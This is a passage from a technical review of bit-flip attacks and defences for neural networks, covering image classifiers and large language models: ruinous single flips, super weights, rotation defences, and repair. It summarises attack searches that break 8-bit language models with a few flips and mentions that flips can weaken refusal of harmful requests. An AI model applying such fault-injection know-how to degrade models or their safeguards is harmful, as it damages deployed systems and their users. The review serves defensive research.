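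Training for random errors also helps against targeted ones. After 160 chosen flips, the unclipped network was useless, while the one trained on random errors still classified 85% of pictures correctly. Stutz and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness "are aligned well". They found this surprising, because training on random noise in images generally doesn't protect against changes chosen by an attacker. They attribute the result to the severity of the random training. At p = 2%, each training step flips about 880,000 bits, 110,000 of them top bits, whereas the attacker can flip at most 640.

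The earlier simplified model, with normally distributed gradients, gives a fairer comparison than these raw counts. With 880,000 random flips among 5.5 million weights, the change in loss has a standard deviation of about 380 units, roughly the increase from the best 90 chosen flips. One random pattern in 44 raises the loss by at least twice that, equivalent to about 180 chosen flips. By this estimate, training with this many random flips would prepare the network for chosen flips in the low hundreds. This is consistent with the measured error, which climbs steeply beyond 160 chosen flips, but the model ignores curvature, so the agreement may be partly luck.

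After training, targeted flips still do far more damage than random ones. A network clipped at 0.05 had an error of 7.2% with about 440,000 random flips, less than two percentage points higher than with none. With the same clipping limit, 320 chosen flips raised the error to 60.8%. Random error training doesn't close the gap either. The network trained at p = 1.5% had an error of 9.4% with about 1.2 million random flips, while 160 chosen flips did more damage to the network trained at p = 2%. At 640 chosen flips, about one bit in 69,000, all of the networks in the table had failed or nearly failed.

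The alignment also holds better on some datasets than on others. The next table gives the worst error on MNIST and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Without clipping, both networks were at chance level or worse after 80 flips.

| Dataset | Training, all with clipping | No flips | 80 flips | 160 flips | 240 flips | 320 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clipping only | 0.38% | 85.09% | 88.81% | 90.11% | 90.26% |
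| MNIST | Random errors, p = 20% | 0.39% | 10.13% | 69.90% | 81.16% | 81.94% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.31% | 11.58% | 28.34% | 41.66% | 71.16% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, aiming for one class | 0.36% | 10.10% | 19.44% | 31.23% | 51.01% |
| TinyImageNet | Clipping only | 37.42% | 54.47% | 82.94% | 96.37% | 99.47% |
| TinyImageNet | Random errors, p = 1% | 42.30% | 58.11% | 76.74% | 99.94% | 99.51% |
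| TinyImageNet | Adversarial | 37.83% | 52.91% | 61.06% | 97.73% | 99.58% |

On MNIST, clipping alone hardly helped. Training with random bit errors helped greatly at 80 flips but much less at 160, and it used an extreme error rate, with one bit in five wrong at every step. On TinyImageNet, training with random bit errors raised the error without flips by about five points. It did worse than clipping alone at 80 flips, slightly better at 160, and no better beyond that. The TinyImageNet network is also sensitive to random errors, which raised its error by more than seven points at p = 0.001% with ordinary quantization.

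Even so, the attacks on real DRAM described earlier mostly used 2 to 24 flips, and the random-trained CIFAR-10 network might well survive those. This is less reassuring for networks in ordinary use. Stutz and colleagues stored every parameter in few bits, including the biases and the normalization layers' parameters, whereas most 8-bit networks keep their biases in 32 bits, where a couple of random flips can ruin the network. The number of flips a trained network appears to tolerate also depends on the attack used to measure it. Progressive bit search needed an average of 2,253 flips to push the random-trained network's error above 90%, but the newer attack reached 80% with 640.

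*ObfusBFA* (2025) proposes another way to exploit tolerance of random errors, a defence meant to turn targeted flips into random ones. This could work well for 8-bit weights but less well for 32-bit floating-point weights, where even a random flip can ruin the network's accuracy.

### Adversarial bit error training

Rakin and colleagues had already tried to train against targeted flips in 2019. They borrowed the idea from defences against manipulated images, where a network trains on ordinary and manipulated images together. For each batch of images, they trained on the sum of two losses, one from the original network and one from the same network with one bit flipped by their search. The trained network was no harder to break. Their explanation was that an attacker who can pick from 93 million bits will always find some that the training didn't cover.

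The later version, by Stutz and colleagues, has the same structure but allows far more flips. It looks for weights that minimise

the highest loss that any set of at most k flips can cause.

Finding the true maximum is infeasible, so at each step the program runs ten rounds of the fast attack and trains on the flips it finds. The CIFAR-10 network trained against 160 flips per step, while the 2019 attempt used one flip per step. It also used clipping and group normalization, each of which helps on its own. Any of these differences could explain why only one attempt worked.

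The loss on the attacked weights can be ten to a hundred times the loss on the clean ones, so Stutz and colleagues had to cap the gradients to keep training stable. The result depended heavily on the attack's settings, and training against more than 160 flips on CIFAR-10 didn't make the network more robust.

Adversarial training clearly improved on clipping alone, mostly because it made the first layer less vulnerable. With 320 flips confined to the first layer, the error fell from 60.8% to 12.3%. In the last layer it fell only from 35.9% to 26.2%, which left that layer the easiest to attack. The improvement over random error training was much less consistent. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training was about eight percentage points better at 320 flips and three points better at 640, but slightly worse at 160 and 480. The advantage was far larger on MNIST, especially when the training flips aimed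 for a randomly chosen class at each step, as the strongest attacks do.

### Binary weights and the defence that an attack overtook

Another defence is to use a binary network, which stores each weight as a single bit. Every weight then has one of two values, one positive and one negative. A flip switches a weight from one to the other, so it can never make a weight larger than the rest. Like clipping, this makes the network rely on many weights of similar size.

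According to Stutz and colleagues, the researchers who proposed this defence in 2020 needed 541 flips to break a binary ResNet-20 with progressive bit search. They also concluded that training on targeted flips was not a promising defence. Later that year, Rakin and colleagues ran their class-targeted attack on three versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, including a binary one and a clustered one. They needed only 35.5 flips on average to break the binary version. The clustered version uses a milder form of the same defence, in which an extra term in the training loss pushes the weights into two groups.

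| Weights | Accuracy before | Flips to send every picture to one class | Flips to send one class to another | Flips to do so while sparing other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 91.9% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit, clustered | 91.3% | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Binary | 88.2% | 35.5 | 17 | 16 |

Stutz and colleagues call the binary defence ineffective after this result, which is a little harsh. The binary network still needed about seven times as many flips as the 8-bit one, though it was almost four points less accurate. The original figure made the network look safer than it was because it came from a single search method, and a search with a simpler goal did the same damage with a fifteenth of the flips. *RA-BNN* (2021) still ranked binarization as the most successful of five defences against progressive bit search, ahead of others such as adversarial training and larger networks.

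Clustering offers much less protection. It made no real difference to the attack that makes a network assign every picture to one class, and Tol and colleagues found that it didn't stop their backdoor attack either. Bai and colleagues needed more flips against clustered networks and networks of twice the width, but their attack still succeeded every time.

Binary networks have a second advantage in real memory. They fill only an eighth as many pages as 8-bit networks, so an attack limited to one flip per page can make far fewer flips. For this reason, Tol and colleagues could not plant their backdoor in a binary network, and they consider binarization an effective defence against that attack. They warn that it may not protect against faults that aren't limited to one per page.

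### Flat minima

A network is at a flat minimum if its loss rises slowly when its weights change in any direction. In the earlier estimates, this means a small curvature h. Several training methods are designed to find flat minima because they may help a network do better on new data. Flat minima might also help it tolerate bit flips.

Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, tested this idea. Their method adds a penalty to the loss based on the Hessian trace, which is the sum of the curvatures h over all the weights. Calculating every curvature would be far too slow, so they estimate the sum. If H is the table of all second derivatives and v is a list of random +1s and −1s, then

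trace of H = average of vᵀHv over many random v.

The program can calculate each vᵀHv by taking gradients twice, without writing out H. To keep training stable, it focuses on the 50 largest values and applies the penalty only when the curvature is higher than it has been before.

They then flipped every bit of a small MNIST network with 21,840 floating-point weights and counted the vulnerable weights, using the same 10% threshold as the 2019 study by Hong and colleagues.

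| Training method | Vulnerable weights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,544 | 48.3% |
| AdaHessian | 10,473 | 47.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 10,621 | 48.6% |
| HERO | 10,274 | 47.0% |
| Hessian-aware training | 8,482 | 38.8% |

AdaHessian uses curvature to choose its training steps, sharpness-aware minimization trains the network on slightly disturbed weights, and HERO aims for resilience to small, bounded changes. Pranto and colleagues conclude that such methods don't protect against bit flips. Their measurements suggest a narrower conclusion, because the first two methods barely flattened the networks. On MNIST, the Hessian trace (lower is flatter) was about 124 after ordinary training, 127 with AdaHessian and 134 with sharpness-aware minimization, with large variation between runs. Hessian-aware training lowered it to 87. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether sharpness-aware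 minimization would help in a network it did flatten.

Nearly every vulnerable floating-point weight has exactly one harmful bit out of 32, so the chance that a random flip does damage fell from about 1.5% to 1.2%. In larger networks, the share of vulnerable weights fell by a similar or smaller amount, for example from 40.1% to 33.6% in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The gain is modest, and there is little theoretical reason to expect more, because flatness describes the loss close to the trained weights, and flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight moves it far outside that region.

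Quantized weights can't move as far, so flatness could matter more for them. With progressive bit search on ImageNet, Pranto and colleagues needed 31 flips instead of 13 to ruin a ResNet-18, and 29 instead of 11 for a ResNet-50. The counts of 13 and 11 match the medians from 2019, so they may come from that paper rather than a new run. Yao and colleagues needed 24 and 23 flips for ordinary networks of the same designs, and the improvement over those counts would be much smaller.

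Pranto and colleagues report that 15 random flips cut the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-18 from 69.3% to 0.2% after ordinary training, and to 15.3% after their training method. Fifteen truly random flips would rarely do that much damage even to floating-point weights, and would do almost none to an 8-bit ResNet-18. The flips were probably chosen deliberately, in which case the result doesn't show how well the network tolerates random errors.

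The evidence therefore suggests a small benefit against random flips and a larger but uncertain one against targeted flips. The method takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Applying the penalty only to the last few layers, as in the ImageNet experiments, reduced the factor to 1.18.

### Proving that no flip is harmful

The binary network shows that a measurement based on one attack can quickly become outdated. For random errors, Stutz and colleagues give a statistical guarantee that the average error over their sampled patterns is close to the true average, but a guarantee against targeted flips requires a proof.

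Zhang and colleagues' method produces such proofs for small networks. It replaces the attacked weight with an interval that contains every value a flip could give it, then works out what the network could output. This avoids building and checking a damaged copy of the network for each possible flip.

The small 4-bit network from the start of this report shows how this works. One weight into the first hidden neuron is stored as −7, or 1001. Flipping one bit gives 1, −3, −5 or −8, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight lies between −0.8 and 0.1. The neuron's other weight is −0.3, so for the input (1, 1) its sum lies between −1.1 and −0.2, and ReLU outputs 0. The neuron's output was already 0, so this single calculation shows that none of the four flips can change the prediction.

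The same calculation can cover a range of inputs. If each input is between 0.9 and 1.1, the sum is at most 0.1 × 1.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.16, so the neuron still outputs 0 and the prediction can't change.

The calculation is inconclusive for the output weight stored as −1, or 1111. After a flip, this weight's possible values range from −5 to 7, so the second class's score could be anywhere between −0.71 and 1, which overlaps with the first class's score of 0. An overlap doesn't always mean that a harmful flip exists, because an interval also includes values that no flip can produce, and the intervals can get looser from layer to layer.

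Zhang and colleagues therefore try splitting the interval into smaller pieces. If that fails, they translate the problem into linear constraints with some whole-number variables and give it to an exact solver, which either proves that no flip is harmful or finds a harmful one. Here it would find the flip from −1 to 7. The interval step was up to 30 times faster than checking each flip separately.

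They tested the method on MNIST networks and on networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, none with more than 5,120 hidden neurons. The weights had 4 to 8 bits, and the attacker could flip one to four bits. Most of the networks were provably safe within those limits. But each proof covers only one range of inputs, such as small variations of a single picture, so it doesn't guarantee the network's overall accuracy.

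The default limit of one attacked weight is the more serious restriction. Zhang and colleagues justify it by arguing that current tools can typically produce only one flip, but Yao and colleagues made sets of 13 to 20 chosen flips in real DRAM. The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of attacked weights. A ResNet-18 has 11.7 million weights, which form about 70 trillion pairs.

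## Since 2024: large language models and ruinous single flips

Large language models, which predict the next token of a text (a word or part of a word), are far too big for proofs of this kind. Some have billions of weights. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reports that flipping one bit cut the accuracy of a model with 14 billion weights from 77% to zero. The paper also describes the common expectation that size would protect these models, since they presumably have plenty of weights to spare.

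This research often uses two measures, perplexity and MMLU. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Undamaged language models in the experiments below mostly have perplexities between 5 and 25. MMLU is a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%.

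### Rare failures under random errors

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested random errors on an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. In each of 500 random trials, they flipped each bit of its weight tables with probability p = 0.03%, or about 200,000 flips per trial. Most trials left the perplexity close to its normal value of 25. But 26 of the 500 (5.2%) raised it above 100, which Liu and Chen count as a catastrophic failure, and the worst raised it to 6,442.

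They then broke down some of the failed patterns and found single flips that were enough to cause the failure. Flipping one sign bit raised the perplexity from 25 to 2,480, although the model usually tolerated 200,000 random flips.

At a failure rate of 5.2%, a test of 20 random patterns has a 34% chance (0.948²⁰) of finding no failures. A test needs 57 patterns to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The 5.2% is an estimate from 500 patterns, so the number needed could be anywhere from about 40 to 80.

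Outliers also distort the average, as they did in the earlier tests on a small MNIST network. Among 20 patterns, a single one that gives a perplexity of 6,442 raises the average from about 25 to 346, which is far from both the usual result and the failure. The share of patterns that fail is more useful, and Liu and Chen measured it for four more models at the same error rate, using 1,000 patterns per model.

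| Model (8-bit) | Weights | Patterns that failed | Chance that 50 patterns show no failure | Patterns needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 5.2% | 7% | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.2% | 90% | 1,497 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 3.4% | 18% | 87 |

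The larger Qwen2.5 model failed 17 times as often as the smaller one. Each 0.1% rate comes from a single failure, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

The failure rates also allow a rough estimate of the number of ruinous bits. If a model has N bits that each ruin it alone, a random pattern misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A failure rate of 3.4% corresponds to about 115 ruinous bits out of 52 billion in Qwen2.5-7B, and the same calculation gives about three for Llama-2-7B. This estimate assumes that every failure comes from a single bit, which may not be true. Llama-3.2-1B failed only once, with a perplexity of just 153, which many small errors together could have caused.

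Qwen2.5-7B has 115 ruinous bits, so a random flip has about a 1 in 450 million chance of doing serious damage. At the highest natural error rate measured between 2007 and 2009, one copy of the model in memory without ECC would fail this way about once every 8,000 years, and 10,000 copies would together have a failure about every ten months.

### Extreme activations and super weights

Liu and Chen found that the ruinous flips they traced in OPT-125M all affected weights that multiply the same input channel, which is one fixed position in the list of numbers, called activations, that a layer receives. Most channels in that layer stay between −0.2 and 0.2, but this one reaches about 6. If a flip changes a weight by 0.5, the layer's output changes by at most 0.1 on an ordinary channel and by up to about 3 on the extreme one.

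They checked one ruinous flip in each of three models, and each flip involved a channel among the most extreme 0.3% in its layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the channel's value reached 141.

But an extreme channel can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B's extreme channel feeds more than 17,000 weights in its layer. At p = 0.03%, a random pattern flips the sign bits of about five of those weights, and more than 99% of patterns flip at least one. Yet only 3.4% of patterns ruined the model. So most sign flips in weights fed by an extreme channel evidently don't ruin the model, and something else, perhaps the neuron that the weight feeds, must also matter.

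Researchers studying language model compression had already found that a few numbers in these models matter enormously. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared zeroing a single weight of Llama-7B with zeroing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.7 |
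| One super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |

They call such a weight a super weight. Most of the models they examined had no more than three, and none had more than six. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

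A super weight amplifies an already fairly large activation into an extreme one, which skip connections then carry through the rest of the model. Zeroing the weight shrinks the extreme activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but left the weight at zero, the model regained only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way.

The super weight is an exception to the earlier finding that networks can usually tolerate losing a weight, because the model depends on it. Liu and Chen traced a different weakness, in which flips corrupt apparently ordinary weights and an extreme activation then magnifies the error.

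Researchers disagree about how common super weights are across models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed them in two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, but found that zeroing the largest weights had no effect in some newer models. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight need not be among the very largest. The result does show that looking for large weights is an unreliable way to find the important ones.

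### Spreading out the extreme values

If extreme activations magnify errors, a defender can try to spread them over many channels. Rotated Robustness does this without retraining the model. A layer multiplies its activations X by its weights W. For any matrix Q whose product with its own transpose is the identity,

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The defender stores QᵀW in place of W, and the model multiplies its activations by Q as it runs. Apart from rounding, the output stays the same.

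Suppose a layer has two channels with activations 6 and 0.2 and weights 0.1 and 0.3, so the output is 0.66. The simplest such Q replaces two numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The activations become 4.38 and 4.10, the weights become 0.28 and −0.14, and the output is still 0.66. A flip that changes the first weight by 0.5 now changes the output by 2.2 instead of 3. The same change to the second weight now changes the output by 2.05 instead of 0.1, because the rotation spreads the large activation across both channels.

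Each doubling of the number of channels divides the extreme value by √2, so spreading the value of 6 in OPT-125M over 512 channels leaves about 0.27 in each, close to an ordinary activation. Values from different channels can still add up in the same place, so Liu and Chen do not claim that spreading always lowers the largest activation.

The method saves time by mixing the most extreme channels most thoroughly and the others less. When Liu and Chen instead assigned the same amount of mixing to channels at random, 100 chosen flips raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B to 181,000. With the mixing aimed at the extreme channels, it stayed at 5.3.

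The paper compares the method with three other defences. Forget and Rewire shares the work of important weights with unimportant ones, RADAR checks groups of weights and erases those that look damaged, and QuaRot is a rotation designed to make quantization more accurate. The random tests use 1,000 patterns on each of the four models, and the targeted tests use progressive bit search on eight models, with at most 100 flips.

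| Defence | Failures in 4,000 random patterns | Chosen flips that pushed perplexity above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 2 to 18 |
| Forget and Rewire | 0 | 46 or fewer |
| RADAR | 4,000 | 100 or fewer |
| QuaRot | 0 | 40 to more than 100 |
| Rotated Robustness | 0 | 79 to more than 100 |

Forget and Rewire shows that a defence can survive every random error pattern tested and still fail against targeted flips. The defended models survived roughly 860,000 to 15.7 million random flips per pattern, depending on the model, but 46 or fewer chosen flips broke each one. RADAR was designed for a few targeted flips and fails under random errors. At a random bit error rate of p = 0.03%, about one in seven groups of 512 weights has a flipped sign bit, so the defence erases much of the model.

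Rotated Robustness did best overall, and six of its eight models withstood all 100 chosen flips. QuaRot matched it on the five largest models, so most of the protection there seems to come from the rotation itself.

Zero failures in 1,000 patterns are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and three of the four models failed less often than that even without the defense. Only Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 34 failures to none, clearly shows a lower failure rate. The worst perplexities also fell, for instance from 934 to 6.4 on Llama-2-7B.

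Liu and Chen also calculated how many bits an attacker who knows the rotation would have to flip to reproduce a given ruinous flip. The answer was 1,906 on OPT-125M, 6,133 on Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 on Llama-2-7B. They say explicitly that these numbers are not a lower bound on the flips needed to ruin a model, and progressive bit search ruined the protected OPT-125M with 79 flips.

On an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, the defence increased the time to read a prompt by 5% to 14% and the time to produce each token by 0.5% to 10%. It increased storage by less than 0.6%. It protects only the 8-bit weight tables, leaving the step sizes, the normalization parameters and its own data exposed. Earlier attacks on wide numbers needed only a few imprecise flips. Extending the method to normalization is difficult because normalization applies learned scaling to each channel separately, so rotating the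 channels would change the result.

### How common ruinous bits are

Searches soon found ways to ruin a language model with very few flips. *AttentionBreaker* (2025) introduced a search called GenBFA, which cut the MMLU score of an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. Unlike a broken image classifier, a language model can score 0%, because it has to write out its answer and may produce text that contains no answer.

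Guo and colleagues then looked for single flips in seven models. Flipping an exponent bit can make a floating-point weight enormous, as in the 2019 experiments, so they allowed only flips that kept the weight within its layer's normal range. The table shows how many single flips they found that each pushed MMLU accuracy below 25%.

| Model | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit weights only | 8-bit model, including its floating-point numbers |
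|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 | none | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 | 2 |

The flip counts show no clear trend with model size. Restricting the search to 8-bit weights made ruinous bits scarcer. Across MMLU and a film-review sentiment test, one flip in these weights was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three took 3 to 7 flips. Gemma3-12B looked safe until the search also included the values that an 8-bit model keeps in floating point.

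These counts are minimums, because the search tests only its 100 best candidates at a time. It found 2 ruinous bits in the 8-bit weights of Qwen2.5-7B, while the random failures measured by Liu and Chen suggest there are about 115. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different versions of 8-bit storage and different definitions of failure.

An earlier study, which Guo and colleagues cite, found that targeted bit flips caused no obvious loss of accuracy in language models. It considered only the sign bits of floating-point weights, so the result may be due more to the limited attack than to the models' robustness.

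Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, studied single flips in model files in the GGUF format, which people often use to run language models on their own computers. One flip reduced a model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. Flipping bits from the most damaging group of chosen bits left an average accuracy of 5.2%, against 57.3% for randomly chosen bits. Since 57.3% is well below 73.5%, either the random flips also did some harm or the two results come from different models. Flips in the file's header also reduced accuracy to zero, probably because software could no longer read the file, which is a weakness of the file and not of the network.

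Yan and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more susceptible. In their abstract, however, they call this a negative correlation between size and robustness, which would mean that larger models are more susceptible. Neither the counts by Guo and colleagues nor the random tests by Liu and Chen support a simple relationship between size and robustness.

Chosen flips can also weaken a model's refusal to help with harmful requests, as Guo and colleagues note in their later paper.

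### Flips that carry over to other models

Developers often build new models from a public language model. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, usually combines a language model with a part that processes images. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) asked whether bit flips that ruin a language model also ruin the models built on it.

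The study used five existing search methods, each of which chose 64 bits in each of three public language models. It flipped these bits one at a time in each language model, then at the same positions in three vision-language models built on it. It did not repeat the search for the vision-language models, although further training can change the weights. The table shows how many of the 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half, for the two methods that did the most damage.

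| Language model | AttentionBreaker, language model | AttentionBreaker, vision-language models | Progressive bit search, language model | Progressive bit search, vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 64 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5–6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 62–63 | 44 | 33–46 |

The damage carried over almost completely, which fits the 2019 finding that vulnerable weights in reused layers stay vulnerable. Wang and colleagues simulated the flips, so an attacker would need to make them in real memory.

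The jump from 1 to 64 for Llama-2-7B is mostly due to the difference between the tests. The undamaged language model got 47.1% of the MMLU questions right, so falling to the 25% expected from guessing would be a relative drop of only 47%. The questions about pictures are open-ended, and a broken model gets nearly all of them wrong. Perplexity gives a better idea of the damage to the language model, and 61 of the 64 flips pushed it above 1,000.

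How common ruinous bits appear to be therefore depends on the model, the search and the test. Progressive bit search did little damage to Llama-2-7B in this experiment, partly because the method is designed to find flips that work together, and each flip was tested alone. Gemma-2-2B was the most robust of the three models. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because its activations are less extreme, but they didn't test that explanation.

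Many of the flips made a model give the same output to most inputs, often just a line break, much as damaged image classifiers collapse to one class. At least 14 of the flips that progressive bit search chose in Llama-2-7B made the model give the same answer to more than half of the MMLU questions, while accuracy fell by less than a tenth. Checking for repeated answers would reveal these flips, which a test of accuracy alone could miss.

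### Locating and repairing a flip

A damaged model may be recoverable even without a clean copy. Language models consist of a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running sum that passes up the stack. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) uses this structure to find the damaged block.

Their program scales the contribution of one block at a time, from 60% to 140% of normal, and measures the loss on a few hundred questions. Scaling a healthy block has little effect on the loss. If a block is damaged, the loss rises sharply when the block's contribution is increased and falls when it is reduced. The program then switches that block off.

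| 8-bit model | Accuracy before | After one flip | With the damaged block switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

Removing an entire block, with its many millions of weights, lowered these models' scores by 10 to 13 percentage points, while flipping one bit inside the block lowered them by 58 to 65. Large models do have the redundancy people expected, but it protects them much better against missing parts than against parts that produce wrong values.

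If a clean copy is available, the program compares the two models' internal values, finds the first block where they differ, and then compares only the weights in the affected part. Karamat and colleagues calculate that this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Copying the clean weights back restored the original accuracy every time.

The method found the right block in all eight single-flip tests without a clean copy, four in each model, and raised no false alarms on an undamaged 3B model. Karamat and colleagues chose the flips with GenBFA, so each flip was meant to do obvious damage. A flip that changes the answers to only a few selected prompts would hardly affect the average loss, so the version without a clean copy would probably miss it.
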